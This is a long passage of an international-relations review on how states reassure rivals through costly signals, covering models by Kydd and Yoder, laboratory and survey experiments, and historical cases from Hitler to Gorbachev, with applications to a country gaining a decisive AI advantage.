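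The assumption that a sacrifice hurts both types equally matters more. Here avoiding the war and keeping the chance to trample B are together worth 24 to a greedy A, while avoiding the war is worth 4 to a security-seeker. Sunk costs could therefore separate the types only if each unit hurt the greedy type at least six times as much as the security-seeker. If trampling were worth 200, each unit would have to hurt the greedy type at least 51 times as much. Giving up offensive weapons might hurt a greedy state somewhat more than a peaceful one, but it is hard to think of a sacrifice that would hurt it even six times as much.

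A sacrifice could also separate the two types if a security-seeker had much more to lose from a preventive war than a greedy type did. If the security-seeker would lose 30 in such a war and the greedy type only 4, a sacrifice of 25 would separate them. But there is little reason to expect an attack to hurt peaceful governments so much more.

Some sacrifices remove the means of attack. Suppose either type loses 3 by giving up a certain weapon, and trampling is impossible without it. A greedy A would still give it up, because losing 3 is better than losing 4 in a war. B learns nothing about A's aims from the gesture, but it can relax because A can no longer hurt it.

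Another limitation of the model is that A has nothing to take before it gains its advantage. Even the greediest A therefore waits, unlike the greediest states in the models that Yoder reviews. In reality, a country with a growing lead in AI would probably have chances to coerce its rivals. A greedy but impatient government might take those chances and reveal its greed, while a patient one that expected a very large prize would not.

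### Intentions that change

Even a government that is peaceful now may turn greedy before the advantage arrives, especially if the prospect of dominance makes its leaders more ambitious. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk B will accept. If B would lose 40 by being trampled and 4 by fighting a preventive war, it attacks when it thinks a peaceful A has more than a one in ten chance of turning greedy and trampling it.

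When both types tie their hands, the penalty already deters a greedy government, so it makes no difference if a peaceful one becomes greedy, contrary to the appendix. Changing aims matter when B has held off because it believes that A is peaceful, since that belief can become false. They also matter if a later government is greedier than the penalty allowed for. For example, a penalty of 20 would not stop a government that valued trampling B at 50.

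A binding penalty is therefore more useful to a rival worried about future leaders than proof that the current leaders are peaceful. Patell and Guest suggest that continued diplomacy can also help by giving rivals regular evidence of whether American aims have changed.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

In the model, A is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A real rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Patell and Guest argue that an uncertain rival may need only partial reassurance.

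With the same losses of 40 and 4, suppose B gives each of these three things an even chance, assuming the ones before it hold. Its overall chance of being trampled is then 12.5 percent, which is high enough that it attacks. The United States can prevent the attack without proving that it is peaceful, because reducing the last probability from 50 percent to below 40 brings the overall risk below 10 percent.

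A modest penalty could achieve this if greedy governments differ in how much they want to trample B. Suppose a penalty of 10 would deter a third of them. The last probability would fall from 50 percent to 33, and the overall risk to about 8 percent, although the most ambitious governments would not be deterred. If a rival believes it will eventually catch up, the restraint also has to last only until then.

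Patell and Guest suggest several measures that need no technical breakthrough. Congress could demand a say in any first strike, and the government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Some steps might backfire. New rules for secret AI-derived weapons could reassure rivals about how the United States would use them, but could also lead them to think such weapons are coming.

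### Escrow and foreclosure

Patell and Guest propose that the United States offer stronger reassurance by putting assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its commitments. A fixed return date would let a greedy government wait until it got the assets back and then attack. One solution would be to keep a large number of AI chips abroad indefinitely. The United States could still use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

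Choosing the size of the deposit is also difficult. If powerful AI made the economy grow rapidly, a sum that looks enormous today could soon be trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or using things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A state with a decisive advantage might also take its deposit back by force. But the state would have to strike its rival and the third party at the same time, or the third party could destroy the deposit first.

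Their other proposal, the "foreclosure guarantee", would make trampling impossible or very difficult. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. It could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or that shut down on entering a rival's airspace. The airspace rule would be easier to enforce, because the weapon would need to detect only its own location, not who started the war.

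A rival would have to be sure that the known systems were as harmless as claimed and that there were no secret ones. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A harmless system could still help invent a conventional weapon or build a less restricted successor. A guarantee that bound all later systems might prevent this, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct, and someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles. Patell and Guest present these ideas as speculative and far outside normal national security policy.

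### Making imitation less attractive

The receiver can also reduce what a greedy state gains by pretending, by opposing it to some extent whatever it does. In *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), Yoder models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment. The declining state might strengthen its alliances or restrict some trade even while the rising state is cooperating.

In the first example above, a patient greedy state chose between gaining 2 by seizing the province now and gaining 10 later, which is worth about 6 today. If containment slows its rise and reduces the later gain to 3, waiting is worth only 1.8, so the state seizes the province at once. A cooperative state is then more likely to be peaceful. Containment has to cut the later gain by about two thirds to have this effect. If the state discounted the future by 10 percent a year instead of 5, a cut of about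 43 percent would be enough.

Yoder finds that cooperation under this policy is informative enough to avert preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. But containment also applies to peaceful states, so two states with compatible aims still compete to some extent. A peaceful state might also take containment as a sign that its rival is greedy, and arm in response.

In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder model a declining state that sees how far a rising state has gone and can then choose any response from doing nothing to full-scale war. They find that the option of a limited response prevents war and lets the rising state show its aims by holding back. They conclude that low-level conflict, which policymakers often regard as destabilising, can help rivals build trust.

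Unlike containment, which makes waiting less attractive, withdrawal makes acting now more attractive. In *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (2019), Yoder studies a declining state that pulls back from one region and stops constraining the rising state there. If this raises a greedy state's gain from acting now from 2 to 7, the greedy state moves in and reveals itself. If the rising state leaves the region alone, that is good evidence that it is peaceful. Yoder argues that withdrawal is most informative when the declining state does it early, while it is still strong. It can then use what it learns to oppose a greedy state or accommodate a peaceful one.

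A greedy state that is patient enough will still pass up what the withdrawal offers. If its later gain were 20, worth about 12 today, the withdrawal would have to offer it more than 12. The declining state might then give away most of what it wanted to protect. Containment and regional withdrawal also require the greedy state to have something worth taking now. In Patell and Guest's model it doesn't, so neither policy would expose a greedy A.

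In *The Uncertainty of Decline*, the dissertation that first set out both methods, Yoder found that leaders in four historical cases were largely unaware of what they could learn from these methods. If so, governments that used them got the information by accident and may not have known what to do with it.

### Not knowing which gesture to copy

To copy a reassuring gesture, a greedy state has to know what its rival will find reassuring. Withdrawing troops from a border is an obvious choice, but on many issues what counts as cooperation depends on the rival's preferences. Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty* (2020), show that a state unsure of those preferences has little reason to misrepresent its aims, because it doesn't know which action will please its rival and may as well do what it wants.

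Suppose A prefers an open trading system, and B may prefer either an open system or a closed one. A gains 6 if B approves of its policy and loses 1 if it adopts the closed policy against its own wishes. If A knows that B wants a closed system, it gains 5 by pretending to want one too and nothing by being honest. If A thinks B is equally likely to want either system, it gains an average of 2 by pretending and 3 by being honest, so it follows its own preference and B learns what that is.

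In this example, A pretends only if it is more than 58 percent sure that B wants a closed system. If B's approval were worth 60 instead of 6, about 51 percent would be enough. Uncertainty about the receiver therefore does little to deter pretending when the sender has much to gain from trust, as a sender may during a large power shift. The receiver also removes this uncertainty if it announces what it wants, as Biden's remarks did for the new rulers of Syria.

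Haynes and Yoder illustrate their argument with the split between China and the Soviet Union. The argument seems most relevant to disputes about ideology or the rules of trade, because in a military rivalry each side usually knows that the other would welcome fewer tanks near the border.

### Conduct with more than one explanation

Even after acting aggressively, a greedy state can misstate its reasons. Yoder points out that most models treat a state as either peaceful or greedy on every issue, whereas real states may agree about trade and disagree about territory. Another state cares most about the greedy state's aims on the issues that matter to it. The greedy state therefore has a reason to say that its aggression concerns something the other state cares little about. In the 1930s, for instance, Germany told the Allies that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

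States bargaining over known disagreements, by contrast, have an incentive to be honest about their priorities. If a state says that one of two disputed territories matters more, it gives up some of its chance of getting the other, so it does best to name the one it wants more. To make its commitment to Berlin more convincing, the United States admitted during the Cold War that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. A state trying to reassure a rival gains nothing from such honesty if the issue it cares about is the one that would alarm the rival.

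This ambiguity makes withdrawal a less reliable test. Suppose B's trust in A is one half when B pulls out of a region. Every greedy state moves in, and four in ten peaceful states also move in because they have local grievances there, though they have no wider ambitions. If A stays out, B can be sure that A is peaceful. If A moves in, B's trust falls to 0.29, and B will treat A as greedy. B would be wrong about two in seven of the states it opposed for moving in, and those peaceful states would give the same explanation as the greedy ones.

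## Laboratory and survey experiments with people

In the models, both sides judge the odds correctly and expect each other to do so. Yoder and Haynes tested this assumption by having people play Kydd's two-round game for money.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

The experiment had 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations in 18 sessions at Purdue University. Each session had 24 to 43 games. For each game, Yoder and Haynes paired the subjects at random and gave each one the payoffs of either a security-seeker or a greedy type. Subjects knew their own type and the chance that their partner was a security-seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, mutual cooperation earned a security-seeker $1 and mutual defection earned 33 cents. The stakes of the first round were α times those of the second, where α was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8,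 1 or 2.

After the first round, subjects saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. They also rated their confidence in the guess from 50 to 100 percent, and Yoder and Haynes used this rating to calculate the subjects' trust. Then the subjects played the second round.

If Kydd is right, two security-seekers should cooperate most easily in the second round when the first has moderate stakes. The results fit this prediction. Across all levels of trust, the share of security-seeking pairs that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 percent when α was 0.6, and was markedly lower when α was 0.2 or 2.

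First-round choices explain the peak. Greedy types cooperated much less often at an α of 0.4 than at 0.2, and their cooperation declined more slowly above 0.4. Security-seekers cooperated at a roughly constant rate up to 0.6 and less often at higher stakes. Because copying by greedy types fell at lower stakes than cooperation by security-seekers did, the difference between them was largest at intermediate stakes.

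Security-seekers made less than 60 percent of all cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes (α = 0.2) and nearly 85 percent at the highest (α = 2). If the two types were equally common overall, a security-seeker was less than one and a half times as likely as a greedy type to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as likely at the highest. Subjects' trust rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes, and security-seekers were then more willing to cooperate in the second round.

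Security-seekers cooperated far less than the model predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every pair of security-seekers will cooperate in the second round. With trust of one third, it predicts this at stakes (α) of 0.8 or 1, but 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate at stakes between 0.4 and 1. With trust of two thirds, it predicts this at all six levels of stakes, but the highest cooperation rate was 54 percent, at stakes of 1.

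These rates understate how often individual subjects cooperated, because a pair counted as cooperating only if both partners did. If partners chose independently, a rate of 54 percent would mean that each cooperated about 73 percent of the time. Even so, low initial trust made cooperation significantly harder, as expected from the narrow separation window at low trust.

### Why cooperation fell short

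Predictions were fragile in four of the 14 combinations, where trust is one half and α is below 1. The model predicts that both types will cooperate in the first round, so security-seekers learn nothing and begin the second with trust still at one half, exactly on the threshold. The model counts them as cooperating, but on average they gain nothing by it. If they have the slightest doubt that another security-seeker will cooperate, they do better to defect. Low cooperation in these four cases is therefore only weak evidence against Kydd's reasoning.

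Trust of two thirds leaves more room for doubt about whether other security-seekers will cooperate. If the first round reveals nothing, a security-seeker should still cooperate in the second as long as the others do so at least three times in four. Yoder and Haynes also calculated the payoff from first-round cooperation given how subjects actually behaved. With trust of two thirds and an α of 0.6, cooperating earned a security-seeker an average of 91 cents over the two rounds, against 65 cents for defecting. Cooperating would have earned $1.27 if everyone had followed the model, but other people's caution reduced the reward.

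In the conditions where a security-seeker would have done better to cooperate in the first round, given how others were playing, security-seekers defected 43.4 percent of the time. Some may have defected because they disliked risk. At an α of 0.6, a security-seeker who defects in both rounds is sure of at least 53 cents, while one who cooperates in both may earn nothing.

Yoder and Haynes accept that risk aversion may have contributed, but they think many of the defectors were also too pessimistic. After seeing a partner cooperate, security-seekers who had themselves defected raised their trust by an average of 0.189, while those who had cooperated raised it by 0.254. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time and the cooperators 79 percent. Confusion and boredom are less likely explanations, because behaviour did not change meaningfully during a session and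 most subjects' comments suggested that they understood the game.

Yoder and Haynes seem to overstate their case when they describe the defectors as making the worst-case assumptions that offensive realists attribute to states. Someone who assumed the worst would not have raised their trust at all, but these subjects raised theirs about three quarters as much as the cooperators did. The measure of trust is also rough, because subjects were paid for guessing correctly but not for stating their confidence accurately.

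The variation between subjects is a problem for offensive realism in its usual form, which attributes fear to the absence of any authority above states. All the security-seekers in the experiment faced the same rules, yet only some took the risk. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism may still describe how some people behave, and they turn to psychology, culture and domestic institutions to explain the difference. A suspicious minority also does harm in games it doesn't play, because its presence in the population gives everyone else a reason to be careful.

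Greedy types departed from the model too. At an α of 2, they made about 15 percent of the cooperative first moves, although they could not gain by copying at those stakes. Some subjects may have miscalculated, and others may have disliked cheating a stranger. Giving a student the payoffs of a greedy state does not make the student greedy, so some of this cooperation may not have been mimicry.

### What students and small payments can show

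The experiment was meant to be an easy test. Subjects knew the exact payoffs and chance that their partner was a security-seeker, which no government knows about a rival. If people cannot reassure each other under these conditions, governments may find it even harder. In other respects, cooperation was harder in the laboratory than in diplomacy. Subjects could not talk, and each relationship ended after two rounds, while in some of the models talking or expecting a long relationship makes cooperation easier.

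Yoder and Haynes also chose levels of trust that favoured cooperation. In preliminary trials with trust of one third, subjects cooperated much less than the model predicted, and success peaked at smaller stakes than it implied. Yoder and Haynes therefore added two higher levels. In the full experiment, success peaked at medium stakes at all three levels, and the peak was statistically significant at the lowest and highest. At the highest level the model predicts no peak, because security-seekers should trust each other whatever happens in the first round. Subjects seem to have wanted evidence even when the odds favoured cooperation.

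A security-seeker who cooperated with a defector in the first round lost only 7 cents at the lowest stakes and 67 cents at the highest, whereas a government that misjudges its rival might lose a war. Real danger could make leaders more cautious than students or make them think harder about the odds, and the experiment cannot show which. The finding that greedy types are the first to stop cooperating as the stakes rise is more likely to carry over to governments than the particular stakes at which cooperation peaked.

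Using students as subjects raises a similar problem. Yoder and Haynes expect officials to reason more strategically. If so, officials would follow the model at least as closely as the students did, and the shortfall in cooperation might be smaller. They also note that their subjects, economics students at a highly ranked programme, were well equipped to understand the game. But they cite earlier research in which students and military officers made different choices and handled uncertainty differently. Yoder and Haynes think the optimists must now show that officials would do better. However, rates of cooperation among students are weak evidence about officials in either direction.

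### Receivers who are already suspicious

Yoder and Haynes told both players the same odds. Outside the laboratory, people who see the same gesture may already disagree about the country making it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied this with two survey experiments that asked Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

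Kertzer and colleagues argue that the size of a sacrifice depends on the observer as well as the gesture, whereas theories of signalling usually treat it as a fact about the gesture alone. They reason that people tend to accept information that fits their existing beliefs and dismiss information that does not. In line with this, they found that the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so sacrifices meant to reassure drove opinion further apart. A concession aimed at a suspicious public may mainly please the people who already favoured a deal.

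A widening gap in trust does not by itself prove bias. The gap can widen even between two observers, with initial trust of 0.6 and 0.1, who interpret a gesture in the same way and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

| How much likelier a security-seeker is to make the gesture | Trusting observer | Suspicious observer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any gesture) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
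| 6 times | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 times | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

A weak signal moves the trusting observer further than the suspicious one and widens the gap between them, although neither is biased. A very strong signal narrows the gap. The observers would show bias if they interpreted the same gesture differently, for example if the suspicious one thought a greedy government could easily make the concession and the trusting one thought it could not.

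The table also shows that security-seekers must be nine times as likely as greedy types to make a gesture for it to bring a suspicious observer to a threshold of one half. A gesture they are six times as likely to make is not enough, even though it is slightly more informative than cooperation at doubled stakes was in the laboratory.

People may also respond more strongly to hostile acts than to friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment, compared how a representative sample of Americans reacted when another state mobilised or withdrew troops. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. The study attributes this to a negativity bias.

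Some of this asymmetry could be reasonable. Friendly acts deserve more doubt than hostile ones because a greedy state has a motive to imitate a peaceful one, while a peaceful state seldom has a motive to look greedy. But a peaceful state may also mobilise out of fear, as in Kydd's model of arms races. And few greedy states will copy a withdrawal large enough to spoil any plan of attack, so an observer who ignores such a withdrawal has missed good evidence. The asymmetry makes it hard for a government to reassure others, because one small mobilisation could undo the effect of several withdrawals.

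### Do audiences punish broken promises of restraint?

A promise can reassure without any initial sacrifice if someone will punish the government for breaking it. Experiments have looked for two kinds of punishment, disapproval from a leader's own voters and disbelief from people abroad. The evidence on voters is conflicting.

Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015), in *Backing out or Backing In?*, asked people in the United States and other countries about hypothetical presidents who reversed themselves. Presidents lost support if they threatened to use force and then didn't ("backing out"), or if they promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it ("backing in"). The penalty for backing out was larger.

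Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025) reports that Quek (2017), using a design similar to Levy's, found that the public punishes leaders who break a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated Levy's experiment in 2023, they did not find this penalty for "backing in". Takei suggests that the penalty may depend on the time and context.

That would make it a poor guarantee, because a rival deciding whether to disarm needs to know that voters will still punish a breach in ten years. The larger penalty for backing out also fits Yoder's argument that tied hands work better for threats than for reassurance. These experiments don't rule out a useful penalty in particular cases. For example, a public tired of war might punish a leader severely for starting another.

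Evidence about foreign audiences is more consistent. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and promises peaceful relations in return. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam to divide a different island chain, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

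Respondents rated their belief in China's promise from 0 to 4, where 2 means that China is as likely as not to keep its word. The average was 1.72 among those who read that China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 among those who read that it had kept the agreement. Five years of good behaviour therefore moved the average respondent only from mildly doubtful to unsure. The good behaviour also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand, but it did not make China's threats less believable.

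Respondents trusted China's promise about 0.2 points less on the same scale when China had military superiority in the region. A record of restraint could more than make up for this. The experiment found no clear sign that such a record helps a strong state more than a weak one, though strong states have more doubt to overcome. It also cannot separate the trust gained by keeping an agreement from the trust lost by breaking one, because every respondent read about one or the other.

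Takei's experiment isolates the credibility a country loses by departing from an earlier commitment. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment (peaceful development for China, military restraint for Japan). All participants then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

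News of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and reduced the share of respondents likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two countries was. Takei attributes this difference to people blaming a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances, and adds that Americans may also welcome a stronger Japan.

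The studies of voters and the studies of foreigners measure different penalties, so they do not contradict each other. Neither Cebul and colleagues nor Takei asked whether Chinese or Japanese voters would punish their own government.

Takei concludes that reputation can be a reliable source of credible assurance, but with caveats that are serious for the problem of mimicry. A survey of belief cannot show whether the penalty outweighs what a greedy government gains by breaking its word. Losing a rival's trust may matter little to a government that has already used that trust to catch the rival unprepared. It would probably care more about keeping its allies, but in Takei's experiment Americans were much more lenient towards an ally. Respondents also still wanted to cooperate on shared concerns with a country they no longer believed on other issues, so a government that breaks its word may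 keep some benefits of trust.

### Copied gestures and disbelieved ones

A receiver may justifiably ignore a reassuring gesture because greedy types often copy it. The receiver may also wrongly believe that they do, in which case an honest signal has failed. An outside observer sees a concession and no response in both cases, but an experimenter can tell them apart because she knows everyone's type. At an α of 0.2, more than two in five cooperative first moves came from greedy types, and subjects rightly gave these moves little weight. By contrast, the security-seekers who guessed badly after defecting in the first round misread evidence that other subjects read correctly.

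A larger sacrifice may deter imitators, but an honest sender whose receiver would not believe a gesture of any size needs a different remedy.

Suppose that in the one-sender example the receiver dismisses half of all gestures, however large. Each type then has an even chance of winning trust, so the greedy type stops copying at 1 unit instead of 2, and the security-seeker stops making gestures at 1.5 instead of 3. The separation window remains, but at smaller gestures. If the security-seeker responds to disbelief by offering 2 units, it loses 0.5 on average, even though 1 unit would have been enough to deter imitators.

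Disbelief does the most damage when the receiver misjudges how much a greedy type loses by making the sacrifice. In the same example, a receiver who thinks the greedy type loses only 1.5 per unit, instead of 3, will expect greedy types to copy any sacrifice smaller than 4 units, but the security-seeker will not give up more than 3. No gesture the security-seeker is willing to make will convince this receiver, so it would help more to show the receiver why an aggressor would need the forces being given up.

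## What historical cases show

A historian, unlike an experimenter, has to infer which governments were greedy from their actions and their leaders' private statements. To judge a gesture, the historian must also estimate how much it would have hurt a greedy government, even if a peaceful one made it.

### Germany in the 1930s

Hitler's aims are easier to establish than most leaders'. In February 1933, a few days after taking office, he spoke privately to senior officers about conquering living space in the east. In public he promised peace, and over the next two years he signed two agreements that seemed to support the promise.

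In January 1934, Germany and Poland agreed not to use force against each other for ten years. Germany gave up almost nothing. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and Poland's was more than twice as large, so Germany could not have attacked anyway. The pact did not recognise the existing border, and it weakened Poland's alliance with France. Hitler's only real sacrifice was to overrule diplomats and officers who regarded Poland as an enemy. Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, compared his pacts with Germany and the Soviet Union to sitting on two stools, which he said could not last long. Even so, when Germany annexed part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, Poland did not oppose it and took a smaller piece for itself.

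In June 1935, Germany promised Britain that it would keep its fleet to 35 percent of British tonnage. An expansionist Germany could make this show of restraint without giving anything up. The Treaty of Versailles had allowed it only a few old battleships and no submarines, and its shipyards had still not reached the new limit when war began. By signing, Germany also gained British consent to its rearmament. British ministers had reason to sign even if they did not trust Hitler, because they feared a naval race with Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time. But the agreement also came to stand for goodwill, and in September 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, persuaded Hitler to sign a declaration that called it a symbol of the two peoples' wish never to fight each other again.

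Hitler renounced both agreements in one speech on 28 April 1939. The Polish pact had lasted just over five years and the naval agreement nearly four. Germany invaded Poland four months later.

The claim that Germany wanted only to unite ethnic Germans was just as easy to make. By the end of 1938, Hitler had gained the Saar, the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland, where most people spoke German. A conqueror would have started with the same places that a nationalist with limited aims would have wanted. The occupation of Prague in March 1939 was Hitler's first move that the claim could not explain. Britain promised to defend Poland about two weeks later.

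The models suggest that the greediest states will not bother with pretence, but Germany in 1934 was too weak to seize anything, so even a very greedy government had reason to wait. Hitler's gestures also only had to avoid alarming Britain and France, not convince them. Both countries dreaded another war and were slow to rearm, so they were willing to accommodate Germany even with fairly little trust in it.

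### Khrushchev's troop cuts

Nikita Khrushchev's gestures were much larger. Between 1955 and 1960, he announced four unilateral cuts to the Soviet armed forces. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a study of how American officials judged nine Soviet gestures, describes how those officials explained each cut.

| Announced | Size of cut | Main American explanation |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | Unclear whether the cut was real |
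| May 1956 | 1,200,000 | Modernisation and a shortage of labour |
| January 1958 | 300,000 | New weapons, savings and propaganda |
| January 1960 | 1,200,000 | A real cut, made possible by missiles |

According to official figures, the cuts would have reduced Soviet forces from 5.76 million to 2.42 million. Declassified documents put the authorised strength in 1955 at only 4.8 million, but the planned cuts would still have roughly halved it.

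In 1956, American officials did not think the Soviet troop cuts would hurt an aggressor much. President Eisenhower thought the Soviet Union was copying the United States, which had cut its own army and was relying more on nuclear weapons. Intelligence analysts expected the remaining Soviet troops to become more effective on a nuclear battlefield. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet economy needed the men, and pointed out that a country with enough trained reservists and weapons could immediately expand an army of 2.5 million to 10 million.

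These doubts were partly reasonable. Khrushchev did want to save money and free workers for the economy, and he believed that nuclear weapons had made a mass army unnecessary. A greedy leader with the same beliefs might have made the same cuts. Khrushchev also told the Danish prime minister that proving Soviet peacefulness would "loosen up NATO", which an expansionist would also want. But American military chiefs had been arguing that only nuclear weapons kept the Soviet army from overrunning Europe. If they were right, they should have given more weight to a large reduction in that army.

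Other Soviet actions soon made reassurance harder. In late 1956, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and Khrushchev made nuclear threats during the Suez crisis. In 1958, he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin.

US officials accepted that Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut was real. It included 250,000 officers, and Bowen argues that officials believed it because Khrushchev was visibly risking his position by taking on the army. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, concluded that Khrushchev hoped to defeat capitalism without a general war. But the secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, saw no change in Soviet aims towards Berlin, and the administration's overall view of Soviet aims barely changed. Khrushchev suspended the reductions during the 1961 Berlin crisis.

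A receiver may believe a concession is real because the sender took a political risk to make it, yet remain unconvinced that the sender is peaceful. Hitler, for example, defied his own diplomats and officers over Poland, but other states could not infer anything about his wider aims from that.

Khrushchev's cuts also failed to address Eisenhower's main concern, inspection. The Soviet Union had rejected Eisenhower's proposal for mutual flights over each other's territory, and without inspections Washington could not check what Soviet forces were doing. Accepting inspections might have been a more convincing sacrifice than cutting another million men, but inspectors would also have discovered how few long-range missiles Khrushchev had (four in early 1960).

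### Gorbachev's concessions

When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, US President Ronald Reagan believed that the Soviet Union cheated on its agreements. Gorbachev made four kinds of concession over the next five years.

| Step | What a greedy government would have lost | What Gorbachev risked or lost | Western response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms at home, from 1986 | Control over dissent and information | The Communist Party's hold on power | Some leaders grew hopeful, while others expected a reversal |
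| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles aimed at Europe, and some secrecy | The same missiles and secrecy | More cooperation, but continued fear of the Soviet army |
| Troop cuts announced in 1988 | Part of its capacity for a surprise attack | Military strength and support in the army | Officials believed the cuts but feared a coup |
| Restraint in Eastern Europe, 1989–90 | Most of its empire | A buffer zone and an alliance | Most remaining doubts faded |

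Gorbachev freed the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, let many more people emigrate and loosened censorship. McManus and her coauthors model domestic reforms like these as steps that foreign states cannot exploit, and argue that Gorbachev's reforms began the change in Western opinion. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. In 1987, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, took the reforms as a promising sign for arms talks.

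The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Western critics objected that the treaty removed weapons that deterred a Soviet invasion, so a greedy government might have welcomed it. But Gorbachev also accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which Eisenhower had never obtained. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, argue that agreeing to verification is itself an act of trust, because the state accepts that it is vulnerable.

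At the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops within two years. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, this was out of a total of about 5.1 million. Gorbachev also promised to disband six tank divisions and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. (Bowen's figure of 240,000 troops withdrawn from Eastern Europe appears to include cuts in the western Soviet Union.)

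Gorbachev was cutting about a tenth of his forces, far less than Khrushchev had planned to, but the cuts included units that an invader would need. Time's *The Gorbachev Challenge* pointed to the assault troops and river-crossing equipment, and treated the kind of forces being cut as more important than their number. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation were more sceptical. They asked whether the Soviet Union would disband combat troops or construction brigades, and noted that a shortage of recruits was making such a large force hard to maintain anyway.

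Even after the cuts, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would outnumber NATO's. Some officials under George H. W. Bush, who became president in January 1989, suspected the cuts were a scheme to divide the United States from its allies, according to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. Italian officials worried that they could not maintain defence spending if the public felt less threatened, according to cables published by the National Security Archive (2018). A government in that position has a reason to play down even a concession it believes is sincere.

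Bowen finds that American officials believed the announcement, partly because they knew the Soviet army opposed such cuts. Gorbachev had won the leadership's consent by describing his plans in outline and leaving out the numbers. The risk to Gorbachev made the cuts believable, but it also worried Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who feared that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse his policies. Bush asked for time to review the issues. The National Security Archive (2008) estimates that this delay lost at least a year of possible arms reductions, which assumes that the two sides could have agreed much sooner. The fear of a coup was realistic, since hardliners did attempt one in August 1991.

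Gorbachev's most revealing step was his restraint in Eastern Europe. In 1989, he let the region's communist governments fall, although he had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany alone. He then accepted a united Germany inside NATO. An expansionist government would probably have lost more by these concessions than it could have gained from being trusted. His restraint had limits inside the Soviet Union, where troops killed 14 people in Vilnius in January 1991 while trying to suppress Lithuania's independence movement.

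### Which concessions changed Western minds

Kydd treats the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal, followed by larger foreign policy concessions that built on it. McManus and her coauthors think the signaling began earlier, with the domestic reforms. They argue that before those reforms there was too little trust for arms control to succeed.

The timing supports them only in part. Shultz and Thatcher responded to the reforms before the treaty. But Reagan and Gorbachev had already come close to a deal on sweeping nuclear cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, two months before Sakharov's release, despite low trust. They failed to agree mainly because of a dispute over missile defence. Because the reforms, the summits and the arms talks overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

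Montgomery uses Khrushchev's cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies to illustrate the argument that states can rarely reveal their motives without endangering themselves. Bush's slow change of mind fits this view. Bowen finds that Bush began to reassess Soviet aims only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. The cases of Shultz and Thatcher fit less well, because both responded to reforms that did not expose the Soviet Union to attack.

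Each account therefore describes some of the people involved. A senior CIA analyst placed the turning point in late 1988, after Gorbachev had introduced political reforms at a party conference and removed several conservatives from high office. The analyst recalled that sceptics could no longer dismiss the changes as talk. As in the survey experiments on Iran, people who were already hopeful needed less evidence.

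The West could not exploit Gorbachev's reforms, but they weakened the party's control and helped bring about the Soviet Union's collapse in December 1991. The model's measure of independence leaves out this kind of danger because it covers only what a rival can do. A peaceful dictator who wanted to reassure the West might reasonably decide that his example was too dangerous to follow.

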